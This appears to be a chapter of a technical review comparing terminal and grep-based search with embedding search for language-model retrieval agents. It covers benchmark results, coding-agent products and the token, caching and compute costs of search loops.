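GPT-5.4 nano answered more questions correctly with DCI than with embedding search, even though it found less of the evidence. On a sample of 100 questions, it got 73 right with a terminal and 45 with embedding search. It came across 28% of the documents that the benchmark lists as supporting the answer when using the terminal, compared with 57% when using embedding search. When it could use only grep and a file reader, it still got 61 right.

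Li and colleagues think a terminal helps because it lets the model do more with a document after finding it. The model can search the file for a name, read the lines around it and take the next clue from there. The runs with Claude support this. Claude answered 176 questions correctly with the terminal but not with embedding search. For 59 of these, embedding search had found every supporting document.

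Another possible explanation is that the model has sometimes memorized the answer already. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question was the name of Don Quixote's horse, and the model's first command was a search for "Rocinante", the correct answer. Grep works very well for confirming a guess, but this kind of success wouldn't carry over to a company's private files. In the sample of 100 questions, the model came across at least one supporting document for only 70 but answered 73 correctly, so at least three correct answers must have come from somewhere else, perhaps other documents or memory.

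### Larger corpora

DCI gets much worse as the corpus grows. Li and colleagues added random web pages to BrowseComp-Plus and ran Claude on 100 of the questions. With 200,000 documents instead of 100,000, the average number of tool calls rose from 39 to 87 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000, accuracy fell to 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 runs hit the limit on tool calls. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *DR-DCI* that this happens because broad commands return too many irrelevant lines, while narrow ones often need a clue that the model hasn't found yet.

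Their solution, DR-DCI, brings back the search engine. The model gets a tool called `pull`, which takes a query and a number and copies that many of the top-ranked documents into a working folder. The model then searches the folder with terminal commands and pulls in more documents whenever it has a new lead. With GPT-5.4 nano on all 830 questions, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 71.2%. The average time per question fell from 52 minutes to under two and a half minutes, and the total cost fell from $88 to $35.

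DR-DCI also works on much larger corpora. When Lu and colleagues increased the number of documents from 100,000 to 10 million, the number of correct answers out of 100 fell only from 80 to 70. The working folder never held more than about 1,400 documents. The extra documents were again random web pages, which are easy to rule out.

Much of the model's accuracy still depends on the terminal. When Lu and colleagues stopped the model from searching across the documents in its folder, it got 40 questions right instead of 82, even though it could still see the ranked list and read single files. It also called `pull` about six times as often.

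*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) found the same pattern with an agent that browsed folders of files. Giving it BM25 raised its score on the full corpus from 36.9 to 69.4 and cut its calls per question from 36 to 6. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the model keeps its terminal, but relevance scores determine which files a command reads first and which matches the model sees.

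Showing the model less text also helps. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of what DCI had put in the model's prompt by the end of a run came from documents that were not part of the evidence. The paper's system, IndexAct, responds to a search with the number of matching documents and shows text only on request. In the Harwell example, the model might learn that 40 documents mention Corran and that two of those mention a loan, and then read only those two. IndexAct kept its accuracy as the corpus grew.

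### Training a small model to use grep

The systems described so far rely on models that can already use a terminal. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to do this. A larger model, given the answer to each question, produced examples of good searches for training by working backwards. It looked for a document that supported the answer, then for a document that led to the first one, and so on back to the question. For the Harwell question, it would start with the Northgate loan record, take the name Corran from it, and then look for the record of the purchase.

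The commands at each step could not contain the answer that step was meant to find, which ruled out shortcuts such as searching for "Rocinante". Salemi and colleagues then put the steps in forward order and had the larger model write the reasoning for each one as if it didn't know what came next. After training on 10,000 of these examples, the small model practised on its own and received rewards for correct answers.

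GrepSeek averaged 0.523 on eight question-answering benchmarks. The best competing agent, which used the same base model and was trained with an embedding search engine, averaged 0.495. On BrowseComp-Plus, GrepSeek answered 34% of questions correctly, against 27% for the best competitor. It did significantly worse than the best competitor on one benchmark, PopQA, partly because names with accents didn't match the model's spelling.

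Searches can be slow because every command may have to read the whole corpus. A search through 21 million Wikipedia passages took 5.4 seconds on average. Salemi and colleagues reduced this to 0.07 seconds by preparing a list of the documents in which each word occurs, so that a command reads only files that could match. The list takes 21 minutes to build and is effectively a keyword index, although the model still uses an ordinary terminal. DR-DCI and IndexAct also use indexes. DCI's terminal-like control has lasted, but searching without an index works best for small or fast-changing collections.

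### What the model never thinks to look for

Suppose Corran Ltd had a second lender, and the record lists the arrangement as a "credit facility". The search for "loan" in step 4 would miss that record. The model would have no evidence that anything was missing, since it had already found one loan that fitted.

An empty search result isn't much of a warning either, because it looks the same whether the corpus lacks the information or words it differently. In one of Li and colleagues' failed runs, the question was about a football match in which a player squirted an opponent with a water bottle. Claude searched for "water bottle squirt" and "water bottle scuffle 2019", exact phrases that few reporters would use, and found nothing. It then tried to identify the player from lists of loan signings and its own memory of the season. After 92 turns it answered Inter Milan, but the right answer was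 FC Krasnodar. Claude had noted that it had found no document about the incident.

Exact matching makes this worse. Since grep doesn't rank its matches, a command that shows only the first 20 lines can cut off the best one. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that errors from converting PDFs to text also hide matches, a problem that tests on clean text don't reveal. Embedding search would catch some of these matches, but it too returns results only for the queries the model sends.

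The weakness matters most when a question has many relevant documents. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document that meets a condition, such as every medical paper that reports kidney injury as a side effect. They gave the agents a terminal and ten collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents. When the corpus grew from a tenth of its size to full size, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for one agent with a recent OpenAI model and from 84% to 53% for another.

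The agents were good at judging the relevance of documents they were given. On samples of 100 documents, half relevant, every agent averaged at least 92.9% on F1, a score that combines recall with the share of selected documents that are relevant. In the large collections, the OpenAI agents mostly wrote text patterns and collected whatever matched, so they never judged relevant papers that used other words.

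## Does an agent still need embedding search?

An agent that can retry its searches often does about as well with keyword search as with embeddings. Embeddings still help when the relevant text uses words the model is unlikely to guess, and in some tests the best results came from using both.

### What each tool does well

Keyword search keeps similar names apart, and its results also change more when the model changes its query. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, point out that a reworded query tends to stay close in meaning to the original, so an embedding search returns many of the same passages. Requiring or excluding one more word in a keyword search changes the results at once.

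Keyword search is also easier to maintain. An embedding index needs new vectors for every passage that changes, and for the whole corpus if the developer switches embedding models.

Embedding search works better when a document's wording is hard to guess, as with the Corran loan, which was recorded as a "credit facility". An agent with a keyword tool can try synonyms, but only those it thinks of, and extra searches take time and tokens.

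Plain grep becomes impractical on very large corpora, as the results for direct corpus interaction showed. Developers often give this as another reason to use embeddings, but a keyword index with BM25 ranking solves much of the problem.

### Coding agents

Developers of coding agents have tried both embedding search and keyword search extensively. Keyword search suits code because functions and variables tend to have distinctive names, and programmers have to spell each name the same way throughout a program.

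Augment, a company that sells a coding assistant, built an agent that solved 65.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified* (2025) reports that Augment tried adding embedding tools but found grep and find (which locates files by name) sufficient. The same article calls embedding tools critical to Augment's commercial product. Customers' codebases are often much larger than those in the benchmark, and customers describe their problems more vaguely. In an interview, jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent (Lessons from Augment)*, the engineer Colin Flaherty said that the agent's persistence made up for its simple tools, and that he expected embeddings to matter more for code the model hadn't memorised in training.

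Augment still uses embeddings. Its *Auggie tops SWE-bench Pro* describes a bug in the automation tool Ansible that required a fix in a low-level function. Most agents with text search found only the high-level functions, while Augment's index led its agent to the function that needed fixing. This is a single example, and Augment chose it while selling its own product.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has dropped embeddings. In November 2025 it reported that embedding search, which it calls semantic search, made its agent 12.5% more accurate. According to Cursor's *Semantic & agentic search*, the test compared grep plus embeddings with grep alone on questions about code, and the improvement was largest in projects with at least 1,000 files. But Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, shows that Cursor removed semantic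 search from its list of agent capabilities on 8 July 2026.

In the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff said that models had become so good with grep that semantic search no longer helped meaningfully. The agent now uses Instant Grep, a keyword index stored on the user's machine. One user objected that it had become harder to search for a concept without knowing its name, such as finding the code that handles shipping updates without remembering that it is called `ShippedProcessor`. The staff replied that the agent tries several likely terms at once and that this had worked well in testing, but they gave no figures.

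Other companies still give their agents embedding search, including GitLab (*Semantic Code Search*). GitHub added it to its Copilot coding agent in March 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026), tasks took 2% less time and quality did not change.

One academic test strongly favours embeddings, but the systems it compared differed in more than their search tools. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), an agent with embedding search answered 65.2% of questions about code correctly, against 46.2% for a system that used grep and similar commands. In the grep system, one agent planned the work and a second one searched and sent back a condensed result. The hand-off between them caused 41.8% of that system's failures, which is about 22 of every 100 runs and more than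 the 19-point gap between the systems.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. It used 1,265 descriptions of code changes in ten Python projects to measure how well each method ranked the files edited in each change. On curated bug reports, embedding search scored 0.121 higher than BM25 on nDCG@10 when both searched the same 1,000-character pieces. The lead shrank to 0.034 when BM25 searched whole files, which suits it better. On the raw text programmers submitted with their changes, embedding search kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125.

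Small differences in the wording of a query can change whether BM25 or embedding search does better. For one change to the data-analysis library pandas, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh when the query was a plain description of the fault. When the query was the programmer's own title for the change, which began with "DOC", BM25 favoured documentation files and ranked the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked it first.

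Embedding search's remaining lead came mostly from descriptions that lacked the rare words in the code. Xue and colleagues had a language model guess the relevant function names, file names and error terms from each description, then added the guesses to the BM25 query. BM25 then scored 0.054 to 0.081 higher than embedding search, but only the largest lead was statistically significant. A coding agent makes similar guesses whenever it writes a grep command, which helps explain why it can often manage without embeddings. The guesses may be worse for a company's private code, since the language model may have seen these ten public projects in training.

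Search may not be what limits these agents. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix nine bugs using an index, file commands such as grep, or both. In all three setups, the agent tended to fix the main fault and miss related changes elsewhere.

### Ten pairings of model and harness

Sen and colleagues compared the tools on a different kind of text, long chat histories between a user and an assistant. They used 116 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark. Some questions are about a fact or preference the user mentioned once, and others require the agent to combine information from several sessions or work out the order of events. Each question has its own history of 39 to 66 sessions, most of them irrelevant.

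The researchers tested five models in four harnesses, for a total of ten pairings. Chronos is their own harness, and the other three are the command-line agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each agent could use either grep or embedding search with a reranker, as often as it liked. The harness either put the results directly in the prompt (inline) or saved them to a file that the model had to open or search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

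| Harness | Model | Embeddings, inline | Grep, inline | Embeddings, file | Grep, file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Chronos | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Chronos | GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| Chronos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Chronos | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
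| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

With inline results, grep scored higher in all ten pairings, by an average of 11 points. Sen and colleagues think this is because the answers often depend on exact strings, such as dates and counts, which grep finds easily.

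With results in files, each tool scored higher in five pairings, and the averages were almost equal. GPT-5.4 in Codex with grep fell from 93.1% with inline results to 55.2% with files, a loss of 44 questions out of 116. The search tool was the same, so the likely cause is the extra work of opening the file and finding the useful lines. The harness mattered even with inline results. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code, a larger gap than most of those between the two search tools.

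### How far to trust the ten wins

With 116 questions, a score near 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Grep's lead of 1.7 points with Opus in Claude Code is a difference of two questions. The consistency across ten pairings is better evidence than any single gap, but all ten used the same questions, so a sample that happened to suit grep would have affected them all.

Chronos also helps its grep-only agents by putting the top 15 results of an embedding search in the prompt before the first tool call. The Chronos half of the table therefore can't show that an agent does well without embeddings. But this help probably doesn't explain grep's lead, because Sen and colleagues describe nothing similar for the command-line agents, and grep's average lead with those agents was also about 11 points.

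A second experiment contradicts the first. Sen and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant history, from 5 sessions in total up to the full history, and always showed results inline. Across nine pairings and five history lengths, embeddings scored higher in 26 of 45 comparisons and grep in 18, with one tie. Ten of grep's 18 wins were with Claude Code. With the full history, embeddings scored higher in five of the nine pairings.

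That full-history condition appears to be identical to the inline condition in the first experiment, but the scores are very different. With grep in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 76.7% in one table and 94.0% in the other, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 55.2% and 81.9%. In the second experiment, the grep scores for three models in Chronos also differ from their full-history scores by exactly the same amounts: −0.4, 0, +0.8 and −4.4 points with 5, 10, 20 and 30 sessions. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Sen and colleagues explain neither the mismatch nor the pattern, so the claim that grep is better needs replication.

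A later test on the same benchmark, LongMemEval, found almost no difference between embeddings and grep. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) presents a memory system for agents and reports its accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol and various search tools. The system scored 94.0% with embeddings and 93.6% with grep, a difference of two questions out of 500. It scored 95.2% with embeddings and keyword search together.

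### Keyword agents against standard RAG

*Keyword search is all you need* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues, 2026) compared a keyword agent with a standard RAG system. The agent searched PDF files with grep-like commands as often as it needed to. The RAG system searched once and retrieved up to five passages of 300 tokens. Both used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The results don't support the paper's title. On five sets of documents, the agent's score for answer correctness averaged 91.5% of the embedding-based RAG system's. The agent never scored higher, even though it ran many searches and the RAG system ran only one. Both scored 0.587 on documents about the Solana blockchain. On Paul Graham's essays, where the wording is harder to guess, the agent scored 0.58 and the RAG system 0.73.

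The agent was better on a subset of FinanceBench, the questions about company filings. It averaged 32.7% over three runs, against 24.24% for RAG. (The paper's text gives 30.4% for the agent, and its table 32.7%. Suresh and colleagues' figure for standard RAG in their test of AgenticRAG is also 24.24%, so it probably comes from this subset.)

### Boolean queries instead of embeddings

Zeng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving both agents the same search loop. Their system, LogicalRAG, lets the model write Boolean queries, which can require words, allow alternatives and exclude terms. For the Harwell Mills question, the model might write:

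```
"Corran Ltd" AND (loan OR "credit facility") NOT shipping
```

A keyword index selects the documents that meet these conditions, and BM25 ranks them. The rival agent used the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, but sent ordinary-language queries to BM25 and an embedding model. Its search tool merged the two lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage the score

1 / (60 + rank in the keyword list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the embedding list)

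A passage ranked third on both lists gets 0.032, while a passage ranked first on one list and missing from the other gets 0.016. The method therefore favours passages that both searches rank fairly high.

On three collections of about 6,000 to 11,000 passages, LogicalRAG answered 78.4% of questions correctly on average and the rival 80.7%. Most of the difference came from MuSiQue, where they scored 59.5% and 66.2%. On a much larger corpus built from Wikipedia, LogicalRAG averaged 71.7% and the rival 71.6%, so the embeddings showed no benefit there. Building the keyword index for that corpus took 1.27 hours, while the rival needed 52 hours, 41 times as long, because it also had to compute the embeddings.

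The Boolean operators contributed little. When Zeng and colleagues removed them, average accuracy on a sample of the Wikipedia questions fell from 73.6% to 71.2%. Most of the performance came from an ordinary keyword search that the model could repeat.

LogicalRAG was also less likely to make up an answer. Zeng and colleagues removed the evidence for 400 questions from each dataset and counted wrong answers that the remaining documents didn't support. The rate was 8.3% for LogicalRAG and 12.8% for the rival. One empty result is ambiguous, but Zeng and colleagues think repeated empty results make it clearer to the model that the evidence is missing. Embedding search keeps returning passages on related subjects, which can look like evidence.

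### A corpus of near-identical numbers

Embeddings did worst in *Beyond Top-K*, which used a single 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat. Table rows make up 87% of the report's lines. Thousands of figures have similar labels, so the passages containing them have similar vectors. A figure's unit often appears only in a heading, typically 13 lines above it, and the two units used differ by a factor of 100.

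The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 51 questions with different search tools:

| Search method | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| READ: an agent with keyword search, an outline and a file reader | 58.8% |
| One BM25 search | 51.0% |
| One search with BM25 and embeddings, plus a reranker | 29.4% |
| An agent with embedding search | 27.5% |
| One embedding search | 15.7% |

Retrieving 16 passages instead of 8 raised the score for a single embedding search to 35.3%, still well below READ's score. Poorly divided passages can't explain the gap between BM25 and embeddings, because both searched the same passages, and the researchers had copied the headings that give units into those passages. The agent with embedding search could retry as often as READ could, but retrying didn't make up for searching with embeddings.

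READ's lead over a single BM25 search was not statistically significant. Of the 22 questions that only one of the two got right, READ answered 13 and BM25 answered 9. The experiment therefore favours keyword search over embeddings on this document, but doesn't show that the agent was worth its extra cost.

The choice of questions also somewhat favoured READ. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and added two batches after an earlier 25-question version showed no significant differences. They acknowledge knowing, when they added them, that the new questions covered areas where searching by passages is weak. The score for one embedding search fell from 24.0% to 15.7% as the benchmark grew.

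### Matching the tool to the question

Keyword search is the better starting point for questions about names, codes and figures, and for following references from one document to the next. In a test with 50 coding tasks, Rogut (2026), in *Benchmarking semantic code retrieval on Claude Code*, found that keyword search with grep did better when an early search turned up a name that the agent could trace through other files, while embeddings did better when several files did similar things under different names.

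In the same test, embeddings made the agent's reading more selective without clearly helping it find more. Of the files that standard Claude Code opened, 65% were relevant. The share rose to 87% when Rogut added embedding search and limited each read to 50 lines, but standard Claude Code still found the largest share of the relevant files. (Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells a database for embedding search.)

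Embeddings are more useful for text by many authors who don't share a vocabulary, such as chat messages, essays and customer complaints. They also work for images and recordings, which grep can't search. Smaller models may need them more. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, LogicalRAG with a 4-billion-parameter model scored about three points below the agent that also had embeddings, and the gap closed with stronger models.

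A developer with a mixed corpus can't easily choose in advance between keyword and embedding search for each question. Xue and colleagues tried classifiers and language models, and none could predict which method would do better on a given query. Merging the two ranked lists every time worked better than either method alone, including on 539 test queries they had set aside. On a corpus like the Gujarat report, though, the embedding results are so poor that merging them in does worse than keyword search alone.

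## What does model-led retrieval cost in tokens, money and time?

In the running example, using a leading model costs about $8 per question to read the whole corpus, about $4 to run a search loop of ten calls, and about 4 cents to answer from the results of one embedding search. Prompt caching, a discount on text the provider has already processed, sharply reduces the first two costs. It reduces waiting time much less, because each call in a loop depends on the previous one.

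### Counting the tokens

Whole-corpus prompting reads a million tokens for every question. (An exhaustive scan reads the same million, plus a copy of the instructions with each batch.)

A loop reads less of the corpus but reads it repeatedly, since the harness resends the history with every call. Suppose the prompt starts with *s* tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and question, and each turn adds *r* tokens, mostly search results. The first call reads *s* tokens, the second *s* + *r*, the third *s* + 2*r*, and so on. Over *T* calls the input adds up to

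*Ts* + *rT*(*T* − 1)/2

With *s* = 10,000, *r* = 8,000 and *T* = 10, the model reads 100,000 + 360,000 = 460,000 tokens. Only 82,000 of these are distinct; the rest are repeats. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so the total rises quickly in long searches. Over fifteen calls the model reads 990,000 tokens, about as many as the whole corpus contains, and over twenty calls it reads 1.72 million.

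With embedding search, the embedding model reads the million tokens once, in advance. The language model then reads perhaps 2,000 tokens per question, made up of ten passages and 1,000 tokens of instructions.

### Prices in late 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the cheap end, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, exactly an eightieth of those rates. The table assumes that a model writes 500 tokens per call:

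| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole corpus in the prompt | 1,000,000 | 500 | $8.02 | $0.10 |
| Loop of ten calls | 460,000 | 5,000 | $3.88 | $0.049 |
| One embedding search | 2,000 | 500 | $0.036 | $0.0005 |

The first row treats the corpus as if all of it fitted in the context window.

The choice of model affects cost more than the choice between the first two methods. Reading the entire corpus with Luna costs a fortieth as much as running a loop with Fable. The costs of real loops fall in the same broad range as these estimates. On BrowseComp-Plus, Li and colleagues' terminal agents cost $1.22 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.11 with GPT-5.4 nano.

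### Prompt caching

When a model processes a prompt, it computes vectors for each token, which later tokens use when they attend to it. With prompt caching, the provider stores these vectors. If the next prompt begins with the same text, the provider loads the vectors for that text instead of computing them again.

The match has to start at the first token, because each token's vectors depend on everything before it. A change anywhere makes all the later vectors wrong. If a developer replaces document 5,000 in the running example, the provider can reuse at most the first 4,999 documents. A line with the current time at the top of the prompt would make the cache unusable for the whole corpus. A search loop suits caching because the harness normally adds text only at the end. Deleting old search results from the middle of the history saves tokens but loses the cache from that point on.

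Anthropic charges extra to store text for discounted reuse. According to its *Pricing*, writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price to keep text available for five minutes, and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading from the cache costs 10% of the normal price on most models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the cost of reusing processed text by 75% when it released Fable 5.1 in September, which lowered that model's rate to 2.5% of the normal input price. Fable 5.2 has the same rate, at $0.20 per million tokens. OpenAI charges $0.01 per million tokens for cached text on Luna and offers storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours.

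In the ten-call loop, the provider writes each of the 82,000 different tokens to the cache once and reads the other 378,000 from it. With a write price of $10 per million for Fable 5.2, which follows from the usual 1.25 multiplier, the costs become:

| Method, with caching | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole corpus, first question | $10.02 | $0.125 |
| Whole corpus, each later question before the cache expires | $0.22 | $0.010 |
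| Loop of ten calls | $1.10 | $0.017 |

Of the loop's $1.10 cost on Fable, cache writes account for 82 cents, the model's output for 20 cents and rereading for 8 cents. With caching, the squared term in the formula adds little to the cost. Twenty calls cost $2.33, about twice as much as ten, but would cost $14.16 without caching.

Caching also changes which method is cheaper. If a team asks Fable twelve or more questions within five minutes, putting the whole corpus in the prompt costs less in total than running a loop for each question. With the one-hour cache, the threshold is 19 questions. But if the questions arrive ten minutes apart, a five-minute cache expires every time, and the team pays $10 per question instead of $8. Saving money this way doesn't help if the model can't find the evidence. With 10,000 documents in its prompt, Gemini 3 Flash ranked the right document first for only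 16% of questions.

### When does an index pay for itself?

An embedding index pays for itself after

*N* = *I* / (*c* − *e*)

questions, where *I* is the cost of building it, *c* is the cost per question of the alternative, and *e* is the cost per question of embedding search. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* gives a price of $0.13 per million tokens for the company's best embedding model, so the running example costs 13 cents to index.

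The index saves about $1.06 per question compared with a cached loop on Fable, so it pays for itself on the first question. On Luna it saves 1.6 cents per question and pays for itself on the ninth, or on the second with OpenAI's smaller embedding model, which costs $0.02 per million tokens.

These figures don't account for the difference in quality between an answer from a single search and one from a loop on hard questions. A developer who needs the loop can still give it the index as a tool, which adds a one-time cost of 13 cents. Recomputing every vector each night would cost 13 cents a day. At this size, price is a poor reason to avoid embeddings, though the engineering work of keeping an index up to date may justify doing so.

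Hosting can cost more than the embeddings. OpenAI charges $2.50 per thousand calls to its file search tool, or 0.25 cents per search. That is about five times the cost of the tokens Luna uses to read the results and answer. Nine searches in a loop would add 2.25 cents to the 1.7 cents for Luna's tokens. Storage is free up to one gigabyte, which is more than enough for the running example and its vectors.

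### Computation grows faster than the bill

Full attention over a prompt of *n* tokens involves about *n*²/2 pairs of tokens. A prompt of a million tokens is 100 times as long as one of 10,000, but it has 10,000 times as many pairs.

Besides computing attention, the model transforms each token separately, and that work grows in proportion to *n*. In a standard design whose internal vectors have *d* numbers, each layer needs about 24*d*² arithmetic operations per token for these transformations, and on average about 2*nd* for attention. The two are equal when *n* = 12*d*, or 96,000 tokens if *d* is 8,000. With the same *d* and a million tokens, attention takes about ten times as much computation as everything else, so each token takes about 11 times as much in total as it does in a short prompt.

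The customer pays the same for both tokens. Anthropic states that it bills a request of 900,000 tokens at the same rate per token as one of 9,000. Providers used to charge customers for some of the difference. In October 2025 Anthropic billed requests over 200,000 tokens at a separate rate, and in September 2026 OpenAI still charged double the input rate for GPT-6 Astra prompts above 272,000 tokens. OpenAI also doubled Luna's input rate for long prompts in an earlier price list. At that rate, the whole-corpus question would have cost 20 cents instead of 10. The companies' current lists have a single rate. Outsiders can't tell whether their models avoid some of the pairs, as BlockSearch does, or short prompts are subsidising long ones.

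A loop therefore saves more computation than money. If the provider caches the loop's history, ten calls involve about 3.4 billion token pairs, roughly 150 times fewer than putting the whole corpus in one prompt. Without caching, the loop still costs about half as much money as the single prompt.

### NVIDIA's retrieval agent

The best measurements of what a loop adds and what it requires come from NVIDIA. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity: Performance and Costs of Agentic Retrieval for Complex Tasks*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an embedding search engine and asked the model for a ranked list of documents. (Li and colleagues' paper on terminal search has the same main title.) Because the output is a list, they could score the retrieval separately from any answer.

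The agent is instructed to find all the relevant documents. Its first prompt also contains the results of an ordinary embedding search on the user's question. These results save it a search and show it what kind of text the corpus holds, such as theorems or descriptions of functions. The agent has three tools. `retrieve` takes a query and a number *k* and returns the *k* closest documents. `think` returns nothing, and the model uses it only to plan. `final_results` ends the run with a ranked list and the reasons for it, or returns an error if the list has the wrong length.

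Runs sometimes fail, for example because the history outgrows the context window. The harness then uses reciprocal rank fusion to merge the ranked lists from all the searches so far, so the user still gets a result.

The researchers used two benchmarks. ViDoRe v3 consists of business documents from ten fields, in six languages. BRIGHT, which Suresh and colleagues also used, asks questions that share few words with the relevant documents. On each benchmark they tried a stronger and a weaker embedding model. The scores are nDCG@10, out of 100:

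| Benchmark | Embedding model | Embedding search alone | Agent with gpt-oss-120b | Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViDoRe v3 | Stronger | 64.4 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| ViDoRe v3 | Weaker | 55.8 | 62.4 | not tested |
| BRIGHT | Stronger | 38.3 | 41.3 | 50.8 |
| BRIGHT | Weaker | 19.6 | 33.9 | not tested |

The paper's main reported gain of 8.7 points is the average for Opus across two benchmarks, ViDoRe (4.9 points) and BRIGHT (12.5). The open model gpt-oss-120b gained only 2 to 3 points with the stronger embeddings, possibly in part because it stopped searching sooner. On ViDoRe it made 2.4 searches per question, compared with 9.2 for Opus.

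The agent partly makes up for weak embeddings. With a gpt-oss agent, the gap between the two embedding models shrank from 8.5 points to 4.0 on ViDoRe and from 18.7 to 7.4 on BRIGHT. But the stronger embedding model alone still beat the agent with the weaker one on both benchmarks, so a developer with poor embeddings would probably do better to replace them before paying for an agent.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues measured costs only on ViDoRe, where the agent helped less:

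| Per question | Embedding search | Agent with gpt-oss-120b | Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.67 seconds | 78.6 seconds | 136.3 seconds |
| Input tokens | none | 768,900 | 759,400 |
| Output tokens | none | 5,400 | 6,200 |

The two agents averaged 107.4 seconds, 160 times as long as embedding search, and used about 764,100 input and 5,800 output tokens. At the prices above and without caching, those tokens would cost $6.34 on Fable 5.2 and about 8 cents on Luna. With Opus, users would wait more than two minutes for a gain of 4.9 points in nDCG@10. That could be worthwhile for a legal search, but it would be far too long for a shop's search box.

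gpt-oss used slightly more input than Opus even though it made about a quarter as many searches. The paper doesn't explain why, but gpt-oss may have retrieved more documents per search or used more turns on `think`, each of which resends the history.

Some of the delay in systems like this comes from the software around the model. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues first connected the search engine through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models tools. Each run had to start a separate server and reload the corpus's vectors into memory, and every search crossed a network. They replaced this with a single search engine inside the agent's program, which loads the vectors once and serves many agents.

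One argument for the loop is that it works on different kinds of material without changes. In March 2026 NVIDIA's agent ranked first on the ViDoRe leaderboard and second on BRIGHT's. INF-X-Retriever led BRIGHT with 63.4, well above NVIDIA's agent, but scored only 51.0 on ViDoRe. Using NVIDIA's embedding model raised its ViDoRe score to 62.3, still below the 64.4 that the embedding model scored on its own. A company with one well-defined type of question may therefore get more from a specialised system than from an agent.

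### Larger embedding models and longer queries

Some ways of using a language model cost more than a plain embedding search but less than a search loop. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026) measured two of them on BRIGHT. The study tested BM25 and 13 embedding models, but no search agents. Some of the embedding models were built from language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but these still turn each text into one vector and run once per question.

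| Retriever | Time to index all 12 tasks | Time per question | nDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 3.7 minutes | 62 ms | 14.5 |
| SBERT, a small embedding model | 34 minutes | 12 ms | 14.9 |
| E5-Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 40 hours | 231 ms | 17.9 |
| GTE-Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 32 hours | 209 ms | 23.3 |
| Diver, 4 billion parameters | 6 hours | 28 ms | 29.4 |

E5-Mistral took 662 times as long as BM25 to index the documents and scored only 3.4 points higher. Indexing would be faster in practice, since the researchers fed the models one document at a time. Diver, whose developers trained it for questions that require reasoning, was faster and more accurate than the larger general models, so size alone was a poor guide to performance. Even the slowest of these models answered in a quarter of a second, compared with NVIDIA's 107 seconds.

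The second option is to have a language model expand the question before a single search. When GPT-4 expanded the queries to about 745 tokens, BM25's score rose from 14.5 to 27.0, close to the 29.4 that Diver scored without expansion. Diver's score rose to 32.3 with the expanded queries. Expansion made results worse on competition mathematics and LeetCode programming problems, where the original question is already precise and the extra text mostly adds noise.

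Abdallah and colleagues rate this as highly efficient for BM25, which needed only 14 more milliseconds to process the longer queries. Their rating leaves out the time GPT-4 took to write those queries. At 140 tokens per second, writing 745 tokens takes more than five seconds. That is still far quicker than a loop, and the extra text would cost about 3 cents on Fable 5.2.

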